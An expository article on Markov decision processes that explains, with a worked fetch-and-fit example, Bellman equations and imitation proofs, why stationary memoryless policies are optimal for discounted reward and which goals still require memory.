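# Why memoryless policies suffice for goal pursuit in Markov environments

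## What are a Markov environment, a goal and a memoryless policy?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent acting in a partly random environment. At each step, the agent sees the environment's state and picks an action. The agent then receives a reward, which may be zero, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The model came from operations research, where its early uses included inventory, machine repair and direct mail. It is now the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving rewards.

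It is a basic theorem about MDPs that an agent that acts only on the full current state can earn as much reward, on average, as one that keeps a complete record of its past. This can sound false, because an agent without memory would seem unable to run a two-stage errand: it would forget having finished the first stage. It can also sound trivial, if "state" includes everything worth remembering. Both reactions come from the loose everyday meanings of "state", "goal" and "memory", so the definitions matter more here than they usually do.

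### Where the framework came from

The mathematician Richard Bellman laid the groundwork in the early 1950s. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) argues that a decision-maker needs only a general rule that gives the decision at any stage in terms of the current state, rather than a full schedule of future decisions. He contrasts this with what he calls the classical approach, which is to list every possible sequence of decisions, compute the return from each, and take the best. The list becomes unmanageable after a moderate number of stages, and the method is virtually impossible once chance affects the outcomes. Bellman's alternative rests on his principle of optimality, which is that whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to.

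Ronald Howard arrived at the model while working on how to mail catalogues to customers of the retailer Sears, Roebuck. As Howard (2002) recalled, the model had about 50 states and one transition per season, and the reward was the marginal profit less the cost of the catalogues mailed. The best policy gave up some immediate return to influence customers' future states, and was predicted to raise profit by a few percent, or several million dollars a year. Howard found that policy by successive approximation, then spent about six months working out a more direct method, which he published in *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960), a book that grew out of his 1958 MIT thesis. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell (1962) credited the book with solving the version of the problem in which later rewards count for less, which is the version defined below.

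### A small example: fetch and fit

Szepesvári's lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* define an MDP as a tuple $M = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \gamma)$. Here $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are finite sets of states and actions. The probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ is $P_a(s,s')$, and the expected immediate reward for taking $a$ in $s$ is $r_a(s)$. The discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, sets how much a delayed reward is worth.

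Suppose an agent must fetch a part and fit it. In state A it has no part, and its only action is to fetch one, which works half the time. In state B it holds the part and can fit it fast or carefully. Fitting fast succeeds with probability 0.8, but if it fails, the agent drops the part and returns to A. Fitting carefully succeeds with probability 0.5, and if it fails, the agent still holds the part. Success earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

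| State | Action | What can happen | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (no part) | fetch | B with probability 0.5, A with 0.5 | 0 |
| B (part in hand) | fit fast | End with probability 0.8, A with 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B (part in hand) | fit carefully | End with probability 0.5, B with 0.5 | 0.5 |
| End | none | End with probability 1 | 0 |

The last row is a convention that lets the same formulas cover tasks that end and tasks that go on forever. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their reinforcement learning textbook, treat the end of a task as a state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward.

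The better way to fit the part depends on how hard it is to get another. The example also shows that an agent can complete a two-stage errand without memory. It doesn't need to remember that it finished fetching the part, because the part is in its hand.

### The Markov property belongs to the description

The assumption that gives the model its name is

$$\Pr(S_{t+1}=s' \mid S_0,A_0,\dots,S_t,A_t) = P_{A_t}(S_t,s').$$

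The left side is the probability of the next state given everything that has happened, and the right side depends only on the current state and action. In the example, a fast fit from B succeeds with probability 0.8 no matter how many attempts the agent needed to get the part or how many parts it dropped on the way.

Sutton and Barto say the Markov property is best viewed as a restriction on the state, rather than as a claim about the world. The state must include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. The fetch-and-fit world shows why if we leave out of its description whether the agent holds a part, so that A and B merge into a single situation, "unfinished". We assume that the agent can try any of the three actions at any time, and that fetching with a part already in hand, or fitting with an empty hand, changes nothing.

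Suppose two runs start without a part and are both still "unfinished" after two steps. In the first run, the agent fetched twice. It holds a part with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, so a fast fit will finish the task with probability $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. In the second run, the agent fetched once and then tried a fast fit, which did not finish the task. It either never had the part or has just dropped it, so its hand is empty and another fast fit will finish the task with probability 0. The current description and the next action are the same in both runs, but the probability of finishing is different. The Markov property therefore no longer holds, although nothing about parts, hands or fitting has changed. An agent that saw only "unfinished" would benefit from remembering its own actions, which is the situation of hidden state.

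Adding information to the state can make a process Markov when it otherwise would not be, a method usually called state augmentation. For example, given a moving body's inertia and the forces on it, its position determines where it will go next only in combination with its momentum. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Problems* use this pair from classical mechanics as their model of a state. In *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957), Bellman considered a machine with $k$ possible sources of failure. The chance of trouble from each source depends on how many items the machine has produced, so he let the state be a list of counts $(n_1,\dots,n_k)$, where $n_i$ is the number of items made since the last inspection of source $i$. Because these counts summarize the past, a rule that uses only the current state can decide when to inspect.

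If we augment the state until it includes the entire history, the Markov property holds automatically, but the theorem becomes trivial because a "memoryless" agent that acts on this state remembers everything. The theorem is therefore interesting to the extent that the agent can observe the state directly in its current environment, as it can see the part in its hand.

### Goals and value

In an MDP the goal is to make the expected sum of discounted rewards as large as possible. If a run pays $r_{A_0}(S_0)$ at the start, $r_{A_1}(S_1)$ one step later and so on, its return is

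$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_{A_t}(S_t).$$

Blackwell interpreted the discount factor in terms of money. A unit of income $n$ days from now is worth today the discount factor to the power $n$. Suppose the agent starts in A, fails to fetch, then fetches, then fits fast and succeeds. The payment of 1 arrives two steps late and counts for $0.9^2 = 0.81$. For an agent that always fits fast, this run has probability $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.2$.

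In this example, discounting gives the agent a reason to prefer one way of fitting the part to the other. Without it, an agent that kept trying would eventually collect a total of exactly 1 either way. Sutton and Barto pose a similar puzzle about a maze robot that gets 1 for escaping and nothing otherwise, and shows no improvement. The discount factor governs how far ahead consequences count, which is separate from how far back the agent can remember, so an agent with no memory can still be very farsighted.

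The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, is the return to expect when starting in $s$ and following $\pi$:

$$v^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[R \mid S_0 = s\right], \qquad v^{*}(s) = \sup_{\pi} v^{\pi}(s).$$

The second formula defines the optimal value, the best that any policy could achieve from $s$. An optimal policy attains this value from every state. The supremum has to range over all policies, including those that remember the entire past. Szepesvári remarks that writers on reinforcement learning often define the optimum among memoryless policies alone. That is convenient, but it assumes that policies with memory can't do better, which is what needs to be proved.

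Some goals cannot be expressed this way. Sutton and Barto hypothesise that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. The formulas above are narrower still, since the reward $r_a(s)$ depends only on the present state and action. For example, no reward on A, B and End expresses the sensible goal "fit the part without ever having dropped one".

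### Four classes of policy

Policies differ in what they may take into account. The classes below run from widest to narrowest, and each contains the ones beneath it.

| Class | What the choice depends on | Form of the rule | Example for an agent in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-dependent | all states and actions so far | $\pi_t(a \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t)$ | fit fast, but carefully after the first drop |
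| Time-dependent | the current state and the clock | $\pi_t(a \mid s_t)$ | fit carefully for ten steps, fast from then on |
| Stationary randomised | the current state | $\pi(a \mid s_t)$ | fit fast with probability 0.7, otherwise carefully |
| Stationary deterministic | the current state | one action $\pi(s_t)$ | always fit fast |

The classes of policy differ greatly in size. Fetch-and-fit has exactly two stationary deterministic policies, because the agent chooses only in B, between two actions. A stationary randomised policy is described by a single number, the probability of fitting fast in B, and a time-dependent policy requires one such number per step. A history-dependent policy requires one for every history that ends in B. The number of these histories doubles with each step, and for an agent that starts in A it reaches 512 at step 10. Szepesvári points out that if the best policy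 could lie anywhere in this widest class, writing it down might take infinite time.

Enlarging a class of policies can never make its best member worse, but in an MDP with a discounted goal, no policy does better than the best stationary deterministic one. Randomising can help when part of the state is hidden. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, define the policy classes for this more general case, using the agent's sensor readings in place of the state.

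The meaning of "memoryless" has shifted in the literature, which can confuse readers of older papers. *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes* (Derman and Strauch, 1966) follows Blackwell and others in applying the word to rules that use the state and the time, whereas Szepesvári's memoryless policies use the state alone. The time records one fact about the past, the number of steps taken so far, so it is cleaner to call a policy that uses it time-dependent and to keep "memoryless" for a policy that acts only on what the agent observes now, which in an MDP is the current state.

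### Three things that go by the name of memory

Even with the classes fixed, "the agent has no memory" can be misread. In *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) argue that reinforcement learning researchers use the word "memory" for quite different abilities and then draw wrong conclusions from their tests. They borrow the terms declarative and procedural memory from psychology. Declarative memory is information about earlier events that the agent uses later in the same episode (one run of a task). Procedural memory is skill that carries over from one episode or environment to another. They note that some studies claim to measure long-term memory with tasks that are MDPs within each episode, where the agent needs memory only to carry skill over.

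A memoryless policy lacks only a record of past events, so an agent in B that follows such a policy cannot tell whether it has dropped a part before.

An agent with a memoryless policy can still have learned a great deal. Suppose it practised on ten thousand parts and ended up with the rule "in B, fit fast". The rule is a result of that practice, though the agent can't recall any of the attempts. In a neural network the rule is stored in the weights, and *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, calls information stored this way parametric memory. Another survey, *AI Meets Brain* (2025), lists parametric memory in language models alongside two other kinds: working memory, which is the text in the model's context window, and explicit external memory, which is material the system retrieves from outside storage when needed. Emptying the context window removes a record of events but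 doesn't change the weights.

The environment can also hold information about the past. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. One observation is an artifact of another if seeing it guarantees that the agent saw the other earlier. For example, when a reader folds down the corner of a page, the fold proves that the page was once flat. By the same definition, B is an artifact of A whenever the task starts in A, because an agent holding a part must once have been without one. Dropping a part leaves no such trace. If dropped parts came back scratched, the agent could see that a part had been dropped without having to remember it, and "fit carefully after a drop" would become something close to a memoryless policy on a richer state.

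The boundary between agent and environment is partly the modeller's choice. Sutton and Barto's general rule is that whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, but they add that the boundary can fall in different places for different purposes. For example, suppose a program writes notes to a file and rereads them at the next step. The program has a record of its past if the file is treated as part of it, but it follows a memoryless policy if the file is treated as part of the environment.

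## Why does remembering the past add nothing when the full state is visible?

In every MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, there is a stationary deterministic policy $\pi$ such that

$$v^{\pi}(s)\ \ge\ v^{\sigma}(s)\qquad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every policy } \sigma.$$

The policy $\pi$ lists one action for each state. The policy $\sigma$ it is compared with may use the full history of states and actions, the current time and randomness. The same list must be best from every starting state. If the best list for starting in A differed from the best list for starting in B, the agent would have to remember where it started to know which one to follow.

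In 1964 Blackwell presented the central idea as a one-shot problem, in an abstract that Celebratio Mathematica reprints. A player observes $x$ and $y$, picks an action, and receives an income that depends on $y$ and the action but not on $x$. If $x$ and $y$ come from a known probability distribution, the player can't gain by letting the choice depend on $x$. Lecture notes such as *Dealing with observations* present this as the principle of irrelevant information. In an MDP, $y$ is the current state, $x$ is the past, and the income is the reward now plus the value of everything that follows. But an agent with memory can let its later choices depend on the past, so what follows may depend on the past too, and a proof has to account for this.

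### The Bellman optimality equation

If $v(s)$ is the most that any policy can earn from $s$, we would expect it to satisfy

$$v(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r_a(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_a(s,s')\, v(s') \Big\}.$$

This is the Bellman optimality equation. We write $Tv$ for its right-hand side, where $T$ maps any guess $v$ at the values to a new guess by one-step lookahead. We have not yet shown that the equation has exactly one solution, or that an agent with memory cannot earn more than a solution gives.

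Take two guesses $u$ and $v$ that differ by at most $d$ in any state. For a fixed action, the two lookahead values differ by at most $\gamma d$, because the reward is the same in both and averaging over next states cannot widen a gap. Choosing the largest value over the actions cannot widen it either. Hence

$$\max_s |Tu(s) - Tv(s)| \le \gamma \max_s |u(s)-v(s)|.$$

Mathematicians call an operation with this property a contraction. There can't be two different solutions, because $T$ would have to leave both unchanged while bringing them closer together. A solution exists because if we start from any guess and keep applying $T$, each change is at most $\gamma$ times the size of the previous one, so the guesses converge. We call this solution $w$.

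Let $\pi$ be the greedy policy for $w$, which picks, in each state, an action that attains the maximum when $v = w$. Write $T_\pi$ for the same lookahead with $\pi$'s action in place of the maximum. It is also a contraction, and its only fixed point is $v^\pi$, the value of following $\pi$ forever. Since $\pi$ attains the maximum, $T_\pi w = Tw = w$, so $v^\pi = w$. The stationary deterministic policy $\pi$ therefore has value $w(s)$ from every state $s$.

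### Why no history-dependent policy earns more

We still need to show that no policy with memory does better than $w$. *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Light, 2026) gives a direct argument that starts from a very loose upper bound and tightens it.

Let $M$ be the largest expected reward for any state and action. No policy's expected discounted reward can exceed $M + \gamma M + \gamma^2 M + \dots = M/(1-\gamma)$, so let $y(s)$ equal this bound in every state. In fetch-and-fit the bound is $0.8/0.1 = 8$, which is far too high for a task that gives a reward of at most 1.

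Take any history-dependent policy $\sigma$ and split its return into the first reward and the rest. After the agent takes $a$ in $s$ and arrives in $s'$, it carries on with some continuation of $\sigma$. The continuation may depend on $s$ and $a$ in any way at all, but it is still a policy that starts from $s'$ in the same MDP, so it earns at most $y(s')$. Whatever action $\sigma$ takes first, its value from $s$ is then at most

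$$\max_a \Big\{ r_a(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_a(s,s')\, y(s') \Big\} = Ty(s).$$

If $\sigma$ randomises its first action, its value is an average over actions and still cannot exceed the maximum.

Since $\sigma$ was arbitrary, $Ty$ is an upper bound on the value of every policy, including all continuations. We can therefore repeat the argument with $Ty$ in place of $y$, which lowers the bound to $T^2y$, then $T^3y$, and so on. These bounds converge to $w$, so no policy has a value above $w$ from any state. The greedy policy's value is exactly $w$, so $w$ is the optimal value $v^*$, even when policies can use the full history.

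Memory lets an agent follow different continuations after different pasts. But if two pasts end in the same state, the Markov property implies that the agent can follow either continuation after either past, and that each continuation earns the same in both cases. The agent can therefore follow the better continuation whenever it reaches that state, without remembering how it got there.

### The solution of fetch-and-fit

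For the two states that matter, the Bellman equation reads

$$v^*(A) = 0.9\,[\,0.5\,v^*(B) + 0.5\,v^*(A)\,],$$
$$v^*(B) = \max\{\,0.8 + 0.9\cdot 0.2\, v^*(A),\;\; 0.5 + 0.9\cdot 0.5\, v^*(B)\,\}.$$

The first line gives $v^*(A) = \tfrac{9}{11} v^*(B)$. Suppose fitting fast is the better choice in B. Then $v^*(B) = 0.8/(1 - 0.18\cdot\tfrac{9}{11}) \approx 0.938$ and $v^*(A) \approx 0.768$. Fitting carefully in B is then worth $0.5 + 0.45 \times 0.938 \approx 0.922$, which is less than 0.938, so these values satisfy the equation. The equation has only one solution, so the agent should always fit fast.

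The figure of 0.922 is for an agent that fits carefully once and goes back to fitting fast if that fails. An agent that always fits carefully does worse still, at about 0.909.

Suppose the agent has dropped three parts in a row and is back in B with a fourth. A fast fit still succeeds with probability 0.8 and a drop still leads back to A, so the fast and careful methods are still worth 0.938 and 0.922. The fast method remains the better choice, though many people would switch to the careful one at this point. Three drops in a row are bad luck, with a probability of $0.2^3 = 0.008$ for any three fast attempts, but they don't affect the fourth.

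In this MDP the odds are given, so we learn nothing about the fast method from three drops. Switching is tempting because, when we don't know the odds, three drops are evidence that the fast method is worse than we thought. A policy of switching to careful fitting for good after the third drop never gains anything, and it loses only about 0.0001, measured from when the first part is in hand, because three drops are so rare.

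A deadline would change the answer. Value iteration starts with $v = 0$ and applies $T$ repeatedly, and the $k$th round gives the most an agent can expect to earn when $k$ steps remain.

| Steps left | Value of A | Fit fast in B | Fit carefully in B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8000 | 0.5000 | fast |
| 2 | 0.3600 | 0.8000 | 0.8600 | carefully |
| 3 | 0.5490 | 0.8648 | 0.8870 | carefully |
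| 4 | 0.6462 | 0.8988 | 0.8992 | carefully |
| 5 | 0.6954 | 0.9163 | 0.9046 | fast |
| no limit | 0.7676 | 0.9382 | 0.9222 | fast |

With two to four steps left, dropping a part is a serious setback because there is little time to fetch another. On the last step a drop does no extra harm, so the agent may as well take the better odds. An agent with a deadline therefore needs a clock, or a state that includes the time left, but it still doesn't need a record of its drops.

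### A proof by imitation

There is another way to see that memory is unnecessary, which is to show that an agent without it can imitate any agent that has it. Derman and Strauch took the main step in their three-page note of 1966. Fix a starting state $s_0$ and any history-dependent policy $\sigma$. At each time $t$, look at the runs of $\sigma$ that are in state $s$ at that time, find the share in which $\sigma$ takes action $a$, and let the imitator take $a$ with that probability:

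$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \Pr{}^{\sigma}(A_t = a \mid S_t = s,\ S_0 = s_0).$$

If $\sigma$ never reaches $s$ at time $t$, the imitator $\pi$ may take any action there. Derman and Strauch prove that at every time, each state-action pair has the same probability under $\pi$ as under $\sigma$.

The proof is by induction on time. At time 0 both policies are in $s_0$ and choose actions with the same probabilities by construction. Suppose the pairs have matching probabilities at time $t-1$. The probability of being in $s'$ at time $t$ is

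$$\sum_{s,a} \Pr(S_{t-1}=s,\ A_{t-1}=a)\; P_a(s,s').$$

The first factor is the same for both policies by assumption. The second is the same because the Markov property makes it independent of how the agent got to $s$. So each state has the same probability at time $t$ under both policies, and multiplying by $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ gives the same probability for each state-action pair.

Suppose an agent starts in A and follows the policy $\sigma$, "fit fast, but carefully after the first drop". At step 3 it has a part in hand with probability 0.175. Runs in which the first two fetches failed and the third worked contribute 0.125, and runs in which the agent fetched a part, dropped it and fetched another contribute 0.05. The agent with memory fits fast in the first group and carefully in the second. The imitator can't tell the groups apart, so whenever it is in B at step 3 it fits fast with probability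 $0.125/0.175 \approx 0.71$.

The imitator sometimes fits fast after a drop, which $\sigma$ never does. Under both policies, each state-action pair has the same probability at each time step, but events at different steps are correlated differently. This difference doesn't affect the expected return, which is a sum with one term per time step, each depending only on the probabilities at that step. The argument doesn't cover goals that depend on the whole course of a run, because they aren't sums of this kind.

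The imitator's rule changes with $t$, which Derman and Strauch's sense of "memoryless" allows. Feinberg and Shwartz, in the *Introduction* to the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, call such a policy "Markov", but they note that the field has no standard terminology for policies and doesn't even agree on whether a "stationary" policy may randomise. Derman and Strauch had a practical reason to allow rules that depend on time. They were interested in maximising one long-run average while keeping others within limits, and the best rule for such a problem may not be stationary.

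With discounting, we can remove the clock as well. Define the discounted visit frequency of a pair as

$$\nu(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr{}^{\sigma}(S_t = s,\ A_t = a),$$

and let $\nu(s)$ be the sum of $\nu(s,a)$ over actions. The usual name for $\nu$ is the occupancy measure. The value of a policy from its starting state is $\sum_{s,a} r_a(s)\,\nu(s,a)$, so two policies with the same visit frequencies earn the same. *The Fundamental Theorem* builds a stationary imitator from them:

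$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\nu(s,a)}{\nu(s)}.$$

To check that it works, count the visits to a state $s'$. Each one is either the start of the run or the result of a step from some other visit, so

$$\nu(s') = \mathbf{1}[s'=s_0] + \gamma \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\,P_a(s,s'),$$

where the first term is 1 if $s'$ is the starting state and 0 otherwise. Replace $\nu(s,a)$ by $\nu(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$, which is the same number by the definition of $\pi$. What results is a set of linear equations for the state frequencies $\nu(s)$, and the imitator's own state frequencies satisfy the same equations. For $\gamma < 1$ they have only one solution, so the imitator visits every state, and takes every action there, as often as $\sigma$ does.

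Starting in A, the policy that switches to careful fitting after the first drop has a visit frequency of about 0.818 for fitting fast and 0.219 for fitting carefully. The stationary imitator therefore fits fast with probability $0.818/1.037 \approx 0.789$ every time it is in B. Both policies earn $0.8 \times 0.818 + 0.5 \times 0.219 \approx 0.764$, slightly below the optimal 0.768.

The imitator depends on the starting state. Suppose an agent fits carefully if its run began in A and fast if it began in B. Its imitator for runs from A always fits carefully, and its imitator for runs from B always fits fast. No single stationary policy has the same value as this agent from both starts.

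Imitation alone gives a stationary policy for each starting state, but that policy may be random and may differ from one starting state to another. *The Fundamental Theorem* uses the greedy policy to get a single policy with one fixed action per state. From every state, the greedy policy is at least as good as any stationary policy, including those that imitate policies with memory, so it is also at least as good as any policy with memory. Randomness is unnecessary because the value of a random choice is an average of the actions' values, which can't exceed the largest of them.

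### One list for all discount factors near 1

The theorem gives one best list for each discount factor, and the list can change when the discount factor does. In fetch-and-fit as it stands, fitting fast is best for every $\gamma$ below 1, although its lead shrinks to nothing as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose instead that a careful fit succeeds with probability 0.6 rather than 0.5. The value of always fitting fast minus the value of always fitting carefully, from B, then has the same sign as

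$$(1-\gamma)\left(\tfrac{10}{11} - \gamma\right).$$

The agent should fit fast when $\gamma$ is below $10/11 \approx 0.909$ and carefully when it is above. A more patient agent gives less weight to finishing on the next step and more to the average time to finish, which is about 1.67 steps for careful fitting and 1.75 for fast.

In this variant, careful fitting stays best for discount factors from 10/11 up to 1. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP similarly has a stationary policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Such a policy is now called Blackwell-optimal.

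Brown University's *Blackwell Optimality*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives a short proof by contradiction that some stationary deterministic policy is optimal for all discount factors $\gamma$ near 1. There are finitely many such policies, so at least one must be optimal for a sequence of discount factors approaching 1. If it were not optimal for all discount factors near 1, some other stationary policy would beat it, from some state, along another sequence approaching 1. The difference between the two policies' values from that state would then have to cross zero infinitely often. But each value is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, so their difference is too, and such a ratio has finitely many zeros unless it is zero everywhere.

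This matters for tasks with no natural discount factor. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) notes that a Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises the long-run average reward per step. So in a finite MDP, an agent that doesn't discount and wants the highest long-run average reward doesn't need memory either.

The argument depends heavily on finiteness. *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* cites an example by Lehrer and Sorin with countably many states, finitely many actions and no randomness, in which no policy is even nearly optimal for all discount factors close to 1. It also cites cases in which such a nearly optimal policy exists but need not be stationary.

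### Infinitely many states or actions

Many practical models have infinitely many states, since quantities such as warehouse stock or the price of a product can take any value in a range. Blackwell extended the discounted theory to much larger state spaces in *Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1965), and Feinberg's *Total Reward Criteria* surveys the results for them. With countably many states, bounded rewards and $\gamma < 1$, stationary policies can come as close as we like to the best that any policy achieves.

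Sometimes there is no optimal policy, only policies that come as close as we like to the upper limit on reward. *The Fundamental Theorem* gives the example of a choice among actions $a = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ with rewards $1 - 1/a$. Each action is worse than the next, so there is no best one, and remembering the past doesn't produce one. According to the abstract in Celebratio Mathematica, Blackwell proved in 1970 that whenever an optimal policy exists, so does a stationary optimal one.

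This result depends on discounting. Feinberg points out that without it, when all rewards are zero or negative, stationary policies can do much worse than others. Suppose an agent must pay a toll every day and may choose any positive amount. A stationary policy pays the same amount each day, so its total cost is infinite. A policy that also depends on the day can pay 1, then 1/2, then 1/4 and so on, for a total of 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, a fixed toll of $c$ has a total cost of only $10c$, which the stationary agent can make as small as it likes. Harrison (1972), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards*, showed that in countable models one can also relax the requirement of bounded rewards, provided that the reward doesn't vary too wildly from one step to the next.

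When the states form a continuum, the proof can fail because expected values are defined only for measurable functions, roughly those regular enough to integrate. Light describes an example from Blackwell's 1965 paper in which states and actions are both numbers between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 if the pair of state and action lies in a certain set and 0 otherwise. That set is a Borel set, which is the standard class of well-behaved sets, but the set of states from which the agent can earn 1 is not. The first application of $T$ therefore produces a function that is not Borel measurable, and the proof cannot continue.

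If policies must be Borel measurable, there may be no stationary policy that is nearly optimal from every starting state. But Feinberg reports that Blackwell and Ralph Strauch showed that, for any probability distribution over starting states, some stationary policy is nearly optimal from all of them except a set of probability zero. Later authors removed this exception by allowing a wider class of functions, as in *Universally Measurable Policies in Dynamic Programming*. These complications don't arise in finite models, where every function is measurable and some action is always best.

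### Finding, storing and learning the policy

The theorem doesn't imply that the best list is easy to find. With two actions in each of 50 states, about the size of Howard's mail-order model, there are $2^{50}$ possible lists, roughly $10^{15}$. Value iteration avoids checking them all. *The Fundamental Theorem* shows that for rewards between 0 and 1, the error after $k$ rounds is at most $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. Bringing this below 0.01 takes 66 rounds when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 917 when $\gamma = 0.99$, so planning for a more distant future takes more computation. Each round takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

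The number of states is usually the main obstacle. A world described by 30 yes-or-no facts has $2^{30}$ states, more than a billion, and in general the best policy needs an entry for each, so even a memoryless policy can require an enormous amount of storage. If an agent has room for only a short list and must treat many different states alike, it is in the same position as an agent that can't see the whole state. The theorem then no longer applies, and memory may help.

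The proofs also assume that the transition probabilities and rewards are known. An agent that has to learn them must keep something from its experience, even if only a running count or an adjusted weight. In fetch-and-fit with $\gamma = 0.9$, fitting fast is better if it succeeds more than 72.5% of the time. The true rate is 80%, but a learner has to estimate it, and would need about 114 attempts for the standard error of the observed success rate to fall to half the distance between these two figures. Once the learner has settled on a rule, it can discard the counts without loss, as long as the probabilities stay the same.

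Even a learner that remembers all its data may be unable to tell when it has found an optimal policy. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2026) constructs learning algorithms whose probability of returning a wrong policy approaches zero as they gather data, for the long-run average criterion and for stricter criteria up to Blackwell optimality. An algorithm can stop after a finite time with a reliable answer only in MDPs where exactly one policy satisfies the Bellman optimality condition. When two actions tie exactly, no finite amount of data can distinguish the tie from a very small difference.

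## Which goals need memory even when the full state is visible?

Derman and Strauch's imitator matches the agent it copies at each time step but not over whole runs, so their argument doesn't cover goals that depend on how the steps of a single run relate to each other.

Suppose an agent in a hub must look behind two doors in two trips, returning to the hub after each. An agent with memory can choose the first door by tossing a coin and then take the other door, so it always succeeds. On each trip it takes each door half the time, so its memoryless imitator tosses a coin on both trips, and half the time it goes through the same door twice. No stationary policy does better, because one that goes left with probability $p$ succeeds with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/2.

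We can fix this by adding two flags to the state, one for each door, and raising a door's flag when the agent goes through it. The goal then becomes an ordinary reward goal, with a reward of 1 on the step that raises the second flag. The rule "take a door whose flag is down" is stationary on the larger state, and it always succeeds.

A clock would work as well as memory here, since the agent could go left on the first trip and right on the second. But suppose each door is locked half the time, independently on every try, and the agent has three trips. The table gives the best chance of seeing both rooms.

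| What the agent may use | Two trips, doors always open | Three trips, doors open half the time |
|---|---|---|
| only that it is in the hub | 0.5 | 0.281 |
| the number of trips so far | 1 | 0.375 |
| which rooms it has seen | 1 | 0.5 |

An agent that knows only the time can do no better than a fixed schedule such as left, right, left, which sometimes sends it back to a room it has already seen. An agent with flags avoids these wasted trips and succeeds whenever it finds an open door on two of its three tries.

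With $n$ rooms there are $2^n$ combinations of flags. In *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) cite a proof that goals like this, where the agent must reach each of several sets of states, can require memory exponential in the number of sets. In their own example with two target sets, a deterministic agent without memory can reach each set with probability 0.7. If the agent remembers whether it has visited a certain state, it can reach one set with probability 1 and the other with probability 0.8.

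### Deadlines and ordered tasks

A fixed deadline adds only a clock to the state, as in fetch-and-fit. But Chatterjee and Doyen (2021) show in *Stochastic Processes with Expected Stopping Time* that strategies for an MDP may need infinite memory when the task's length is random and can follow any distribution with a given average.

Other instructions concern order, such as "collect the key, then open the door, and stay out of the kitchen in between". A finite automaton can track these with a fixed set of internal states $q$ and a table $\delta$ that gives the next state for each current state and event. For the key and the door, four states are enough: no key yet, key in hand, finished, and failed. The reward depends on the history only through $q$.

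Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove studied rewards of this kind in 1996. The current name for such a model is a non-Markovian reward decision process. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) describes how to turn one into an MDP whose states are pairs $(s,q)$. If the automaton reads the state that the agent enters, the transition probabilities are

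$$P'_a\big((s,q),(s',q')\big)=\begin{cases}P_a(s,s') & \text{if } q'=\delta(q,s'),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The theorem of the last section applies to this MDP, so some stationary deterministic policy on the pairs is optimal. The agent has to know $q$, but nothing else about its past.

Toro Icarte and colleagues developed reward machines, automata that also output a reward at each step. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives a mining example in which the machine outputs a reward of 1 at the end if the agent collected gold earlier and 1.1 if it collected platinum. Ordinary reward machines output fixed numbers, so they can't represent a price that varies with the ore's purity. The stochastic version outputs a probability distribution instead.

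The larger state makes learning harder, because what the agent learns about an action in $(s,q)$ doesn't carry over to $(s,q')$ unless the designer tells it that the environment behaves the same way in both. Some goals need more memory than any finite automaton has. For example, "Go through the left door exactly as often as the right" requires a count of the difference, which has no upper limit if the task can go on indefinitely.

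### Targets and risk

A standard goal depends on the expected total reward, but many practical goals depend on something else, such as the chance of reaching a target. Suppose that in each of three rounds, a player chooses between a certain 1 point and an even gamble between 2 points and 0, and wins with a total of at least 4. Every policy has an expected total of 3, so all policies are equally good under the standard goal.

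A player who knows the total should gamble first. If the gamble pays 2, two safe rounds bring the total to exactly 4. If it pays 0, the only hope is to gamble twice more and win both. The chance of success is

$$\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac58.$$

Taking the safe 1 first leaves 3 to find in two rounds, which the player manages half the time at best.

A player who knows only the round has to decide in advance which rounds to gamble on. Gambling once succeeds with probability 1/2, twice with 1/4 and three times with 1/2, while playing safe in all three rounds always fails. Randomising in each round only averages over these plans, so this player's best chance is 1/2. An imitator that matches the best player's probability of gambling in each round gambles in the first, then tosses a coin in each later round to decide whether to gamble. It succeeds with probability only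 3/8.

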